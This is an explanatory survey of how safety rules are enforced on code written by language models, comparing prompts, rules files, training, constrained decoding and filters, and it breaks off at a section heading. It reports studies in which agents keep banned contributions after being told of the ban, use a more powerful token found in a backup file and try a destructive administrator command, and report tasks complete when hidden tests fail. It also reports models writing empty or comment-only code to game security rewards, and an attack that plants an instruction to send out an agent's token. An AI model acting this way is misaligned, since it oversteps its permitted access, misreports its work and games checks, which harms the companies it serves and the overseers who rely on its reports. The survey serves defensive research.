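# Enforcing safety rules on code written by language models: prompting, training, constrained decoding and later checks compared

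## What it means to enforce a rule on generated code

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code. A company can connect one to its own systems so that when an employee types a question in plain English, the model writes a short program to answer it and the company's software runs that program at once, often before anyone has read it. Employees can ask questions that nobody planned for, so the model can write programs that nobody planned for, and most companies will want to forbid some of them. Enforcing a safety rule on generated code means keeping the model from writing a program that breaks the rule, or keeping such a program from taking effect once it is written.

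Suppose a company keeps its customer and invoice records in a database, and someone on the accounts staff asks a model for the customers with overdue invoices. The model writes its answer in SQL, the common language for working with databases. One SELECT statement, which only reads data, is enough to find the customers with unpaid invoices past their due date. The company's rule is "no updates to the database", but a model can break it and still return the correct list. If the invoice table has a status column, a plausible program first uses an UPDATE statement to mark every late invoice "overdue" and then lists the customers with marked invoices. The company's records have then changed, and a customer with whom the sales staff had agreed a later date may now get a reminder.

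### How a model writes a program

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the user's request and the prefix, the part of the program generated so far, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model draws one token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the step. The loop stops when the software draws a special end marker or runs out of a set budget of time or tokens (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*). A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher settings give unlikely tokens more of a chance.

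The probability of a whole program is therefore a product. With *x* for the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the program, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, write it as

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}).$$

Suppose that, after the request about overdue invoices, the model gives SELECT a probability of 0.97 as the first token, UPDATE 0.02, and all other tokens together 0.01. Each further token multiplies the program's probability by at most one, so any single long program is improbable, even a good one. Safety depends on the total probability of all the programs that break the rule. Those that begin with UPDATE have a total of 0.02, or about 20 in every 1,000 such requests. Programs that begin with SELECT can add to the violations, because SQL allows a second statement after a semicolon, and that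 statement may be an UPDATE.

### Where a rule can act

The formula also shows where somebody can intervene. A sentence in the prompt changes *x* and therefore every probability that follows, though nobody can predict by how much. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute *P*. Fine-tuning on examples of read-only code does this, as does RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model towards outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. Constrained decoding leaves the weights unchanged. Before each token is drawn, a separate program, the constrainer, sets the probability of every rule-breaking token to zero and rescales the rest. In the example, UPDATE drops from 0.02 to 0 and SELECT rises from 0.97 to 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

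Once the model has finished generating code, a program can inspect the text. A filter accepts or rejects it according to a fixed rule, while static analysis looks for faults in more depth, also without running the code. The system that runs the code can enforce rules too. For example, if the company gives the model a read-only database account, the database will reject any UPDATE statement, regardless of how the code was produced.

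Developers already combine several of these methods. LangChain publishes a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models. Its stock prompt for database agents, *SQL_PREFIX*, includes a rule only as an instruction to the model, "DO NOT make any DML statements" (DML is the part of SQL that changes data). LangChain's current tutorial also asks for read-only queries in its prompt, but it adds a filter that rejects a query before it runs if it contains more than one statement, does not start with SELECT, or includes any of eight words such as INSERT, UPDATE and DROP. The tutorial also advises developers to keep the database connection's permissions as narrow as the task allows, and warns that its database tools are for demonstration and not for production use.

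When LangChain's filter rejects a query, the model receives the error message and writes another query. This puts the filter between checking and generating, since it checks only finished text but influences which text the user gets. If the software simply generated new programs until one passed, the result would resemble constrained decoding. Rule-breaking programs would have zero probability of being returned, and their probability would be shared among the acceptable ones. However, this method would discard whole programs, while constrained decoding discards single tokens. LangChain's loop differs a little because the error message becomes part of the next prompt and changes the probabilities for the second attempt. The loop is also meant to end after five attempts, but the tutorial's code states that limit only in the prompt.

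### Xu's proposal and the stakes

Mengwei Xu compared these methods in a February 2025 paper about software agents, programs that carry out a user's instructions inside other software. Existing agents worked through an application's API, the fixed set of functions its developers offer to other programs, or through its screen, with clicks and keystrokes. Xu considered neither approach accurate or efficient enough. He proposed giving the model the application's source code and live state, along with permission to inject new code into the program while it runs, and worked through the design on two web-based desktop applications.

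Injected code is riskier because it can reach more of the system. With an API, the developers decide in advance which operations exist, and an agent that has no function for changing an invoice cannot change one. Unless somebody confines it, injected code can call anything the host program can call, with the host's permissions. An invoicing application needs write access to the database because staff use it to edit invoices, so code injected into it has write access too. The read-only account, the simplest gate in the running example, then works only if the developers build a second connection for generated code and block its access to the first. There is also little time to step in. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, in nine seconds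 by its founder's account. The company later recovered the data.

Xu's example of a safety rule was "no updates to database". Xu listed four ways to make a model generate code that follows such a rule: prompting with the rule, RLHF with the rule, fine-tuning on safety-focused synthetic data, and rule-based processing of the output, such as filtering. Xu also named token-level constrained decoding as a more advanced direction. Xu thus counted filtering as part of generating code, and treated static and runtime checks separately because they detect an error but cannot correct it. Other suggestions were a second model as verifier, audit logs, and a database snapshot to restore from. Xu presented all of these as possibilities and expected the best systems to combine several, but warned that formulating the rules would be "challenging and often ad-hoc for developers". Even "no updates to database"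 leaves unclear whether a program may create a temporary table or add an entry to an access log.

*A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026) describes applications with an embedded agent that monitors how people use them and fills in missing functions during execution. To contain the danger, it builds on the programming language Bosque. Marron and Barr argue that Bosque's isolation and purity features keep a generated function from having unintended side effects on the rest of the application. A function without side effects cannot update a database, whatever code the model wrote. The paper presents a vision and does not measure how well this protection works. A company whose invoicing system is written in an ordinary language would have to rewrite at least part of it to benefit.

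### Sound and complete

A constrainer or check is sound if it never lets through a program that breaks the rule, and complete if it never rejects a program that follows it. Biagiola and colleagues express this in terms of sets. Let *T* be the set of programs that somebody wants to allow and *C* the set that the constrainer does allow. The constrainer is sound when *C* is a subset of *T*, and complete when *T* is a subset of *C*.

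A constrainer that permits only a single SELECT of plain column names from one table is sound, because every query it allows only reads data. But it is far from complete. The request about overdue invoices needs a query that combines the customer and invoice tables, and the constrainer rules that query out.

A constrainer that enforces only the grammar of SQL is complete for a rule that allows only read-only queries, because every read-only query is grammatical and so none is rejected. But it also allows UPDATE statements, which are grammatical too. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about types, the rules on which kinds of data an operation accepts. A constrainer that checks only syntax can produce every well-typed program, but it can also produce ill-typed ones.

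Real checks can reject code that follows the rule. LangChain's filter rejects any query that contains the word REPLACE, because SQLite, the database in the tutorial, has a REPLACE statement that overwrites rows. But SQLite also has a REPLACE function, which changes text in the query's result and leaves the table unchanged. The filter therefore rejects a query that lists overdue customers and uses this function to remove the hyphens from their phone numbers.

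During generation the constrainer has only a prefix to check, so the definitions need adjusting. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining a model's output by meaning as well as form, calls a prefix monitor sound if every prefix it accepts has at least one continuation that satisfies the constraint, and complete if it accepts every prefix that has one. "SELECT name FROM" has many permitted continuations, but "UPDATE invoices SET" has none because nothing added later can undo the update. An unsound monitor may let generation continue into a dead end, but this doesn't necessarily release a bad program. The algorithm in *ChopChop* also tests the finished string before returning it, so the output is sound as long as that test is.

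Biagiola and colleagues consider it unrealistic to achieve both soundness and completeness, at least for languages with complex type systems. They advise designers to secure soundness first, because the guarantee of constrained decoding depends on it. This advice seems right for a rule that protects a company's records, because wrongly accepting a query can destroy data, whereas wrongly rejecting one leaves a user without an answer. Some good programs will be rejected as a result, and any fair measurement has to count them.

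### Measuring safety and usefulness together

The easiest way for a model to obey a rule against updating a database is to write no code that runs. Fu and colleagues found a similar case in a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code. When asked for a web function that tests whether an address responds, the model wrote only comments, which a computer ignores. The security measure used at the time counted this as a success because comments contain no vulnerabilities.

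That measure was the number of secure programs divided by the number of distinct programs that compile. Another fault is that it removes duplicates first. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, the measure is 50%, but a developer who picks one of the ten at random has only a 10% chance of getting a secure program.

Fu and colleagues proposed secure-pass@*k* in its place, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* generated programs both passes its tests and is secure. The researcher has the model write *n* programs for a prompt, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the number *sp* that pass both the functional tests and the security check. Then

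$$\text{secure-pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-sp}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right],$$

where the expectation is the average over all the prompts in the benchmark. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* programs that contain no good one, and subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one.

Suppose the model writes ten programs for the overdue-invoice request. Seven return the right customers, and four of those seven also leave the database untouched, so *n* = 10 and *sp* = 4. For *k* = 1, the fraction without a good program is 6/10 and the score is 0.4, which is *sp* divided by *n*. For *k* = 2, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain no good program, and the score rises to 0.67. This higher score is useful only if a person or a test then picks a good program from the pair. Where the software runs whatever the model writes first, as in the running example,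 the score for *k* = 1 is the relevant one.

The choice of measure can change the verdict on a method. The comments-only program came from a model trained with prefix tuning, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added values and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Fu and colleagues found that the trained model scored 71.91% on the old measure, about 18 points above the same model without the training, but its secure-pass@1 was 29.14%, a gain of about 3 points. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examined what several techniques did to programs that had worked before, and found that much of the added security came from deleting the code around a vulnerability or generating irrelevant output. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) therefore argues that secure-pass@*k* is the score researchers should try to raise, and *Functional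 and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses it as its primary metric.

Secure-pass@1 is a limited measure of rule enforcement because it treats harmless and harmful failures alike. Of the six bad programs in the worked case, three returned the wrong customers and did no harm, while three altered the company's records. The score would be 0.4 however many of the six were harmful. It also depends on the program that checks security. *RealSec-bench* (2026) added a second stage to its checking because standard scanners raised so many false alarms.

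In these benchmarks, "secure" means free of known types of vulnerability, which is different from obeying a particular company's rule. One of Fu and colleagues' test prompts asks for a function that unsubscribes a user by deleting an email address from a database. A program that does so safely earns full marks but would break the rule in the running example.

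## Stating the rule in the prompt

A company that doesn't want a model's code to update its database can say so in the model's instructions. This requires no access to the model's weights and no checking program. If the rule turns out to be too strict, a developer can reword it before the next request.

Plain language can also express rules that are hard or impossible to check. "Show only the customer details that the question calls for" is a sensible rule for the accounts staff's assistant, but a filter would have to work out what each question calls for. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,726 explicit instructions for a concrete action from the rules files of public software projects. About a quarter of them would leave no trace in the files an agent produces, and the share was close to half in a sample the researchers labelled by hand. One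 example is "run the linter". The finished code does not show whether the agent ran the linter (a program that looks for style errors and simple mistakes), though a log of the agent's commands would.

A written rule also gives the model a chance to do the job in a permitted way. A model that has read "no updates" can answer the request for overdue invoices with a SELECT statement alone, whereas a filter or a read-only account can only stop the UPDATE. Even after LangChain's filter rejects a query, the model still has to write a permitted one.

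Adding one sentence can greatly change how a coding agent behaves. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes an experiment in which Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu tested two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in projects whose rules file no longer matched the code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to correct this, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

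### How the rule reaches the model

The user's request is only part of what a model reads. The harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands, first assembles a longer text. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, list six sources for it:

- the harness's own default instructions, which users usually cannot edit
- the system prompt, in which the application's developer sets the model's role and general behaviour
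- descriptions of the tools the model may call
- descriptions of reusable skills
- project files such as AGENTS.md
- the user's current request

For the invoice assistant, the natural place for the rule is the system prompt, because the company's developers write it once and it applies to every question. A coding agent usually gets its standing rules from a rules file, which Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot load automatically at the start of a session. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* that each agent's harness looks for its own file name and embeds the file in the prompt in its own way.

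All of this text becomes part of *x*, the prompt in the formula for a program's probability. The rule is only a few of the prompt's many tokens, and nothing in the formula makes them binding. The model has been trained to give weight to instructions, so adding "no updates" should push the probability of UPDATE below 0.02. But the instruction cannot guarantee a probability of zero, and the only way to find the new value is to run the model many times and count how often it writes UPDATE.

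The position of the rule makes some difference. Huang and colleagues gave nine models pairs of contradictory instructions from different sources, and swapped the sources to keep the instructions' content from deciding the result. Over 916 runs, system prompts, project files and user requests tied for highest priority, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. On this evidence, the company should put its rule in the system prompt rather than in the database tool's description. The tie also suggests that a rule in the system prompt has no general advantage over a user's request for the opposite. But the experiment covered only four artificial conflicts, and only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order.

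A plain-language rule can fail because it never enters the model's context, because the model loses track of it or misapplies it, or because the model interprets it correctly but breaks it to complete the task. These failures need different remedies, but a single compliance rate can count all three together.

### Rules that agents do not read

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions from AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on fixing 106 reported defects from 49 such projects, with one rule tested in each case. Some projects ban AI contributions, and others require the contributor to disclose the use of AI, to run certain checks before submitting, or to leave a particular step to a human. None of these rules concerns the safety of the code.

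Each rule was first left where the project had put it, often in a contribution guide that the harness does not load. A human developer usually looks for such a guide before offering a change. The agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. In 242 of the 248 runs that broke a rule, the agent had never opened the file that contained it.

A simple way to prevent this failure is to put the rule in text that the harness always loads, such as an invoice assistant's system prompt. But this guarantees only that the model receives the rule, and the other 2026 studies show how much can still go wrong after that.

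### Rules that agents read but do not apply

Voria and colleagues studied what agents do with rules files in ordinary work. They collected 621 versions of these files from 268 public repositories, and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while those versions were in force. A language model then wrote small programs to test whether a commit followed an instruction. The researchers kept a program only if it passed a minimum number of trial cases and agreed with another program that the model wrote independently. They could test 2,053 instructions against at least one commit.

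The mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but the agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit tested and 37.3% in none, leaving only 8.3% in between. Small samples explain part of this split, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer and about a quarter applied to just one. An agent that breaks a rule half the time will still follow it in three commits in a row one time in eight. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, the agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

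The 60% average is therefore a poor guide for a company that needs to enforce one particular rule. The company has to test that rule with the agent it plans to use. A few trials will reveal a rule that the agent always ignores, but not one that it breaks once in a thousand requests. Such rare failures matter because a single deletion caused the harm at PocketOS.

The figures are rough. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the test programs and found that 67 implemented their instruction correctly. Some faults made compliance look too high and others too low, and Voria and colleagues could not calculate the net effect. Most of the 2,053 instructions concern coding conventions, tests and documentation, and only 18 concern security. Mean compliance with those 18 was 58.6%, close to the overall mean, but they are too few to support a conclusion about safety rules.

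Voria and colleagues also could not observe what the agents would have done without the instruction, so some agents may have done only what they usually do. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an instruction from a model's usual behavior. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules on matters such as code style, workflow, output format and tool use. For many of the rules, they also ran tasks without the rule to see what models did by default. The models complied with 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules that applied, but with only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against the default. Every model did worse on the latter, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

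The exact levels depend heavily on the judge, since another language model contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues tried a different judge on a sample, the two judges agreed only 62.1% of the time. The gap between ordinary and against-default rules is more reliable, because it also appeared in the verdicts that came from fixed programs alone, where it averaged 13 points.

A test of the invoice assistant would have the same problem. In the example, the model begins 97% of its queries with SELECT even without any rule, so a high share of read-only queries would be weak evidence that the prompt works. A more informative test would use requests that make an UPDATE likely and compare the model's answers with and without the rule.

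Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Tsuchida and colleagues added one rule to the rules files of 86 programming tasks, requiring a short marker comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed. This is a style rule, but a program can check it exactly. They worded it in four ways: a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify ...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify ... without ..."). With Claude Opus 5, compliance ranged from 64.2% for the condition to 78.0% for the direct instruction. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, it was 71.6% for the direct instruction and 17.3% for the prohibition. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 21% with every wording.

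The sentence that began with "Never" used a double negative to require the agent to add something, whereas "Never update the database" only requires it to leave something out. These results therefore do not show that prohibitions in general work badly. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence for each style, so a difference between styles may come from the particular sentences used. The safer conclusion is that a wording that works with one model may fail with another, so a company that switches models has to test its rule again.

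Long sessions may also weaken a rule. According to Dhuri, a study by Damon McMillan of 1,650 Claude Code sessions found no detectable effect from the structure of the rules file, but the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions in a session. McMillan presented the decline as an exploratory result. Most of this evidence comes from agents that work over many steps. The invoice assistant writes one short query at a time, so it has less opportunity to stop following the rule.

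An agent can also apply a rule too widely. Dhuri gave four agents small programming projects with and without a 278-word rules file, and scored the results with hidden tests. Three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0% to 67.7% with the rules file. It scored 100% with a neutral file of about the same length, so something in the rules caused the drop, not the extra text.

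Two rules in the file had clashed. One required an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment. The other required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked for. Codex CLI wrote code that required the key even where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never supplied a key, so they failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete when its own tests passed but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

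Dhuri had not planned this clash and accepts Codex CLI's interpretation as defensible, because the file also includes an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The lost third of the score comes from six of twelve very small projects and depends on Dhuri's own reading of the rule. Even so, it shows a drawback of prompting that a compliance rate would not measure. A model that interpreted "no updates to the database" just as strictly might refuse to create a temporary table and leave a legitimate question unanswered.

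### Rules that conflict with the task

Yang and colleagues also tested how often agents comply when shown the rule. In one set of runs, they quoted the relevant clause in AGENTS.md, which the harness loads. In another, when an agent broke the rule, they told it which clause it had violated and asked it to correct its work. The table gives the share of runs that complied. The feedback rows include runs that complied from the start.

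| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse banned work: unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse banned work: rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuse banned work: after feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose AI use: unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose AI use: rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose AI use: after feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
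| Run required checks: unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Run required checks: rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Run required checks: after feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents disclose their use of AI, and feedback got nearly all of them to run the checks. But when the ban on AI contributions was quoted, only GPT-5.5 refused, in three of 30 runs (10%). After feedback that named the ban and asked for the work to be withdrawn, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs. Unaided, every agent also scored 0% on the rule to leave a step to a human, though each had only nine or ten valid runs. With feedback, only DeepSeek followed this rule, in three of nine runs.

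If an agent keeps its work even after someone points out the exact clause, misreading is not the cause. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that add to their work and resist those that would undo it. They suggest that training may cause this, since it rewards agents for finishing tasks and perhaps never for stopping, but they did not test this explanation.

The zero refusal counts may not be a good general measure of disobedience. An agent counted as refusing only if it declined and gave the ban as its reason. The runs took place in a closed copy of the project, where a finished patch and a description stood in for a real submission. The user had asked for the fix, while the ban came from the project, so an agent might have treated the user as entitled to decide. With 30 runs in a group, zero refusals are also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%.

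The result matters most for the database rule when a request has no read-only answer. The request for overdue customers is compatible with "no updates" because a SELECT statement can answer it. But if someone in accounts asks the model to mark an invoice as paid, the model can follow the rule only by declining. That case is much closer to the banned contributions, so a prompt is likely to be weaker there.

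### Tests of safety prohibitions

Very few of these measurements concern a safety prohibition like the one in the running example, though there are some older and indirect results. *RedCode*, a 2024 benchmark of risky code for coding agents, tested safety prompts on models that newer ones have since replaced. Dhuri also cites *SkillShield*, a 2026 study in which security instructions in the system prompt reduced but did not eliminate attacks that made an agent execute harmful actions.

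Dhuri's own experiment came closest to the question. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code in an archive before the run, so that the results could not influence the choice of analysis. Three agents took part in the safety tests: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, the last with a DeepSeek model. Each met four kinds of temptation:

- A service refused the agent's request, while an older route marked "do not use" would have completed the job.
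- The agent's access token did not work, but a more powerful token and a destructive administrator command were within reach.
- Something the agent had to read, such as a documentation file, contained a planted instruction to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package that the task did not need.

Each agent worked through five small projects per temptation. Dhuri repeated these with no rules file, with a rules file and with a neutral file of similar length. The rules file in these tests added a prohibition, such as one against using a credential that the agent had not been given for the task.

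For the first three temptations, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate had a fixed list of forbidden requests for each project and used no language model. It blocked any request on the list, returned an error and recorded the attempt. It passed permitted requests through unchanged.

Behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 of its requests. Dhuri had turned off the products' own permission prompts, so human intervention does not explain the low rate.

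When the service refused a request, the agents stopped and reported it in 44 of 45 runs. This included 14 of the 15 runs with a neutral file and no gate, where the only barrier to using the older route was the words "do not use". The agents did far better here than with banned contributions. One likely reason is that the service had already refused, so the agent had an obstacle to report. Some of the models were also newer than those in the earlier study.

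The clearest sign that the rules file changed behaviour is how often OpenCode used the more powerful token. Without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found in all five runs, and the token reached the service each time. This happened in four of five runs with the neutral file and in none of the five with the rules file. But in one of the runs with the rules file, OpenCode still tried the destructive command and sent seven requests, one of them with an administrator token from a backup file. Its final message then cited the rule that such a command needs a second person's confirmation, so the rule was available to it but did not prevent the attempt.

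Dhuri admits two flaws that prevent a firmer conclusion. Each condition had only 15 runs per temptation, below the minimum of 20 that the plan required for a verdict. Because of a script error, the runs without a file and those with the rules file took place only behind the gate for the first three temptations, so it is unknown how often agents in those two groups would have succeeded in crossing without the gate. The ungated runs all had the neutral file. In 7 of these 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the service, which refused it in three. Agents do sometimes try, then, but these runs cannot show whether a rules file would have stopped them.

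The planned test of code quality could not show a benefit either. The rules file included safeguards for passwords and database queries, but Dhuri found no real bugs of the kinds checked, whether or not the agents had the file. The agents already met those rules without it, at least in projects of 60 to 125 lines.

Dhuri concludes that a rules file is advice and a gate is a control. The difference in how they work supports this more strongly than the experiment does, because the experiment never measured the file's effect on crossings without the gate. The gate did block every forbidden request, but it could do so because Dhuri had built the temptations and could list the forbidden requests in advance.

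## Training the model to keep the rule

Unlike prompting, training changes the weights that turn a prompt into output probabilities. If the company could train its invoice assistant to answer every question with queries that only read data, the rule would apply without a reminder in the prompt. It would still apply if a harness failed to load the file containing that reminder, and nobody would have to find the wording that suits a particular model.

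Training may also cover cases that the rule's writers did not list. LangChain's filter accepts a query such as "SELECT close_old_invoices()", even if the database function it calls changes rows. A model that has learned from thousands of read-only examples might avoid such a function. There is some evidence that security training generalises this way. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on security rules for Python, and it then wrote more secure code in every other language they tested, including C++, Java and Rust.

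Most of the extra work happens during training. The trained model then generates tokens as usual, without running a constrainer at each step. PurpCode is a partial exception because its models write a safety analysis before each answer, which takes extra tokens.

### Learning from safe examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer pairs each prompt with a program worth imitating and adjusts the weights to make that program more probable. For a prompt *x* and an example program *y*, the adjustment reduces the loss

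$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the program's probability. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every token of the example a probability of one. In the running example, the model starts with 0.97 for SELECT and 0.02 for UPDATE. Training on read-only queries pushes the first number up, and the second falls because the probabilities at each step must add up to one. No example has to mention UPDATE.

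Two early training methods, SVEN and SafeCoder, still serve as points of comparison. In 2023, He and Vechev released SVEN, the prefix-tuned model that Fu and colleagues tested. SafeCoder, from 2024, fine-tunes the model itself on secure programs mixed with ordinary programming exercises. Neither method states the rules during training, so the model has to infer from contrasting samples what makes code secure.

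A company could quite easily collect read-only queries from its own logs. But these examples would cover only the requests it collected, and Liu and colleagues consider plain imitation weak in unfamiliar situations.

### Learning from preferences

RLHF starts with comparisons. The model writes two programs for the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. From many such choices, the trainer fits a reward model, which assigns a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to any program. If people preferred program *a* to program *b*, the fitting raises the value of

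$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}},$$

which is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer *a*. The language model then writes new programs, and the trainer adjusts its weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here *P*₀ is the original model, *P* is the model in training, and the average is over programs that *P* writes. The second term penalizes *P* for drifting away from *P*₀, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, *P* could drift towards strange programs that the reward model happens to score highly.

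This objective has an exact solution, at least in theory:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose violations begin with a total probability of 2%, and the reward model scores each of them 3β below every acceptable program. The odds of a violation then fall by a factor of *e*³, or about 20, which leaves a probability of about 0.1%. A larger gap in reward would lower it further, but no finite reward can bring it to zero.

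In this process, the model can learn the rule only from people's choices. A rater who sees that a program returned the right customers may prefer it without noticing the UPDATE statement on its first line. The company would have to tell its raters about the rule, and they would have to read the code.

A newer variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) applied DPO and a related method to five models. Qualities such as readability and coding style improved by 10.6% on average, and functional correctness by a less reliable 4.9%. Sivapiran did not score the code's security, so the study provides little evidence about safety rules. ProSec applies preference training to pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs, and other researchers have since tested it for both security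 and function.

### Learning from an analyser

If a program can recognise violations of the rule, it can replace the human rater. The model writes code, the program checks it and assigns a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the choices that led to high rewards more probable. This training needs prompts but no example answers.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used this approach for database code, among other tasks. Their analyser looks for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker smuggle commands into a query through an input field. It follows the user's input through the program and reports a violation if the input can reach the database without a safeguard. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model for clean reports alone, it learned to write empty programs or comments. They therefore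 combined two rewards:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}.$$

The quality reward is 1 if the analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise, and the function reward is the share of tests that the program passes. Code that does not run gets −1. On SafeSQL, a set of tasks about SQL injection, this training beat every other method tested at all three model sizes. However, the same kind of detector was used for both the reward and the evaluation, so some of the gain may come from code that passes the detector without being safer.

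Good performance can also offset a violation in this formula. With α at one half, a program that passes every test but contains a vulnerability scores 0.5, the same as a secure program that fails every test. A company that wants to protect its records would need a reward that always ranks a program with a violation below one without.

A reward based on an analyser's findings cannot train a model to follow a rule that it never breaks during training. In a pilot of *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) combined a security reward with partial credit for programs that nearly worked, and tested each version of a small model on 20 prompts. Their analyser found no problems in any version's code, including the version without reinforcement learning, so the pilot gives no evidence that the security reward had an effect.

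### PurpCode

PurpCode combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and it resembles Xu's suggestion of fine-tuning on synthetic safety data. Liu and colleagues first collected programs with known vulnerabilities and had a language model write requests likely to produce similar code. To create good answers, they gave a model each request together with three kinds of rules:

- behavioural guidelines, on working out what the user wants and deciding whether to help, help in part or refuse
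- safety guidelines, which list allowed and disallowed content
- coding hints about the vulnerabilities that this request is likely to produce, with good and bad examples

The hints have to be selective because the standard catalogue of software weaknesses has 943 entries. For a request to load a YAML settings file, the answer should cite the catalogue's entry on unchecked input and use yaml.safe_load instead of the riskier yaml.load.

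The model writes eight answers to each request, with its reasoning before the code. A static analyser then looks for vulnerabilities, tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges whether an answer helps an attacker or refuses a harmless question. If any answers pass all three checks, one becomes a training example.

The training example contains the request, the reasoning and the code, but a short safety reminder replaces the long rules, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rule itself. Liu and colleagues call this stage rule learning. The company could use the same method by putting "no updates to the database" in the prompt that generates the examples and keeping only read-only answers that return the right rows.

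The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Liu and colleagues had seen models learn to avoid writing code, because an answer without code always counted as secure. They therefore gave secure code a reward of 1, a refusal without code 0.8 and vulnerable code 0. If a group contains two secure answers, one refusal and one vulnerable answer, the average is 0.7. Training then makes the secure answers more likely, the refusal slightly more likely and the vulnerable answer less likely. If all the other answers in a group are secure, the refusal falls below the average and becomes less likely.

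Liu and colleagues developed PurpCode for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which university teams attacked models that other universities had trained. The table shows how often their 8-billion-parameter model withstood the attacks from three tournaments, each with about 1,000 conversations.

| Training stage | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 32.2% | 33.1% | 32.8% |
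| After rule learning | 92.1% | 84.1% | 66.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 97.7% | 97.8% | 81.3% |

In the third tournament, rule learning cut the share of attack conversations that succeeded from 67.2% to 33.3%, and reinforcement learning cut it further to 18.7%. Liu and colleagues had used findings from earlier attacks to improve their training data, which may partly explain the better results in the first two tournaments. Training lowered the model's score on one test of ordinary coding from 57.6% to 54.1% and barely changed its score on another.

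Prompts written to provoke insecure code can still succeed against trained models, though usually less often than against untrained ones.

These experiments do not show how well the training works without any reminder, because Liu and colleagues kept general safety instructions in the system prompt when they compared their larger model with others. They also needed the supervised stage, because in a preliminary experiment with reinforcement learning alone, the original model's safety reasoning was not good enough to reward and the training was ineffective.

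### SecCoderX and the problem of empty programs

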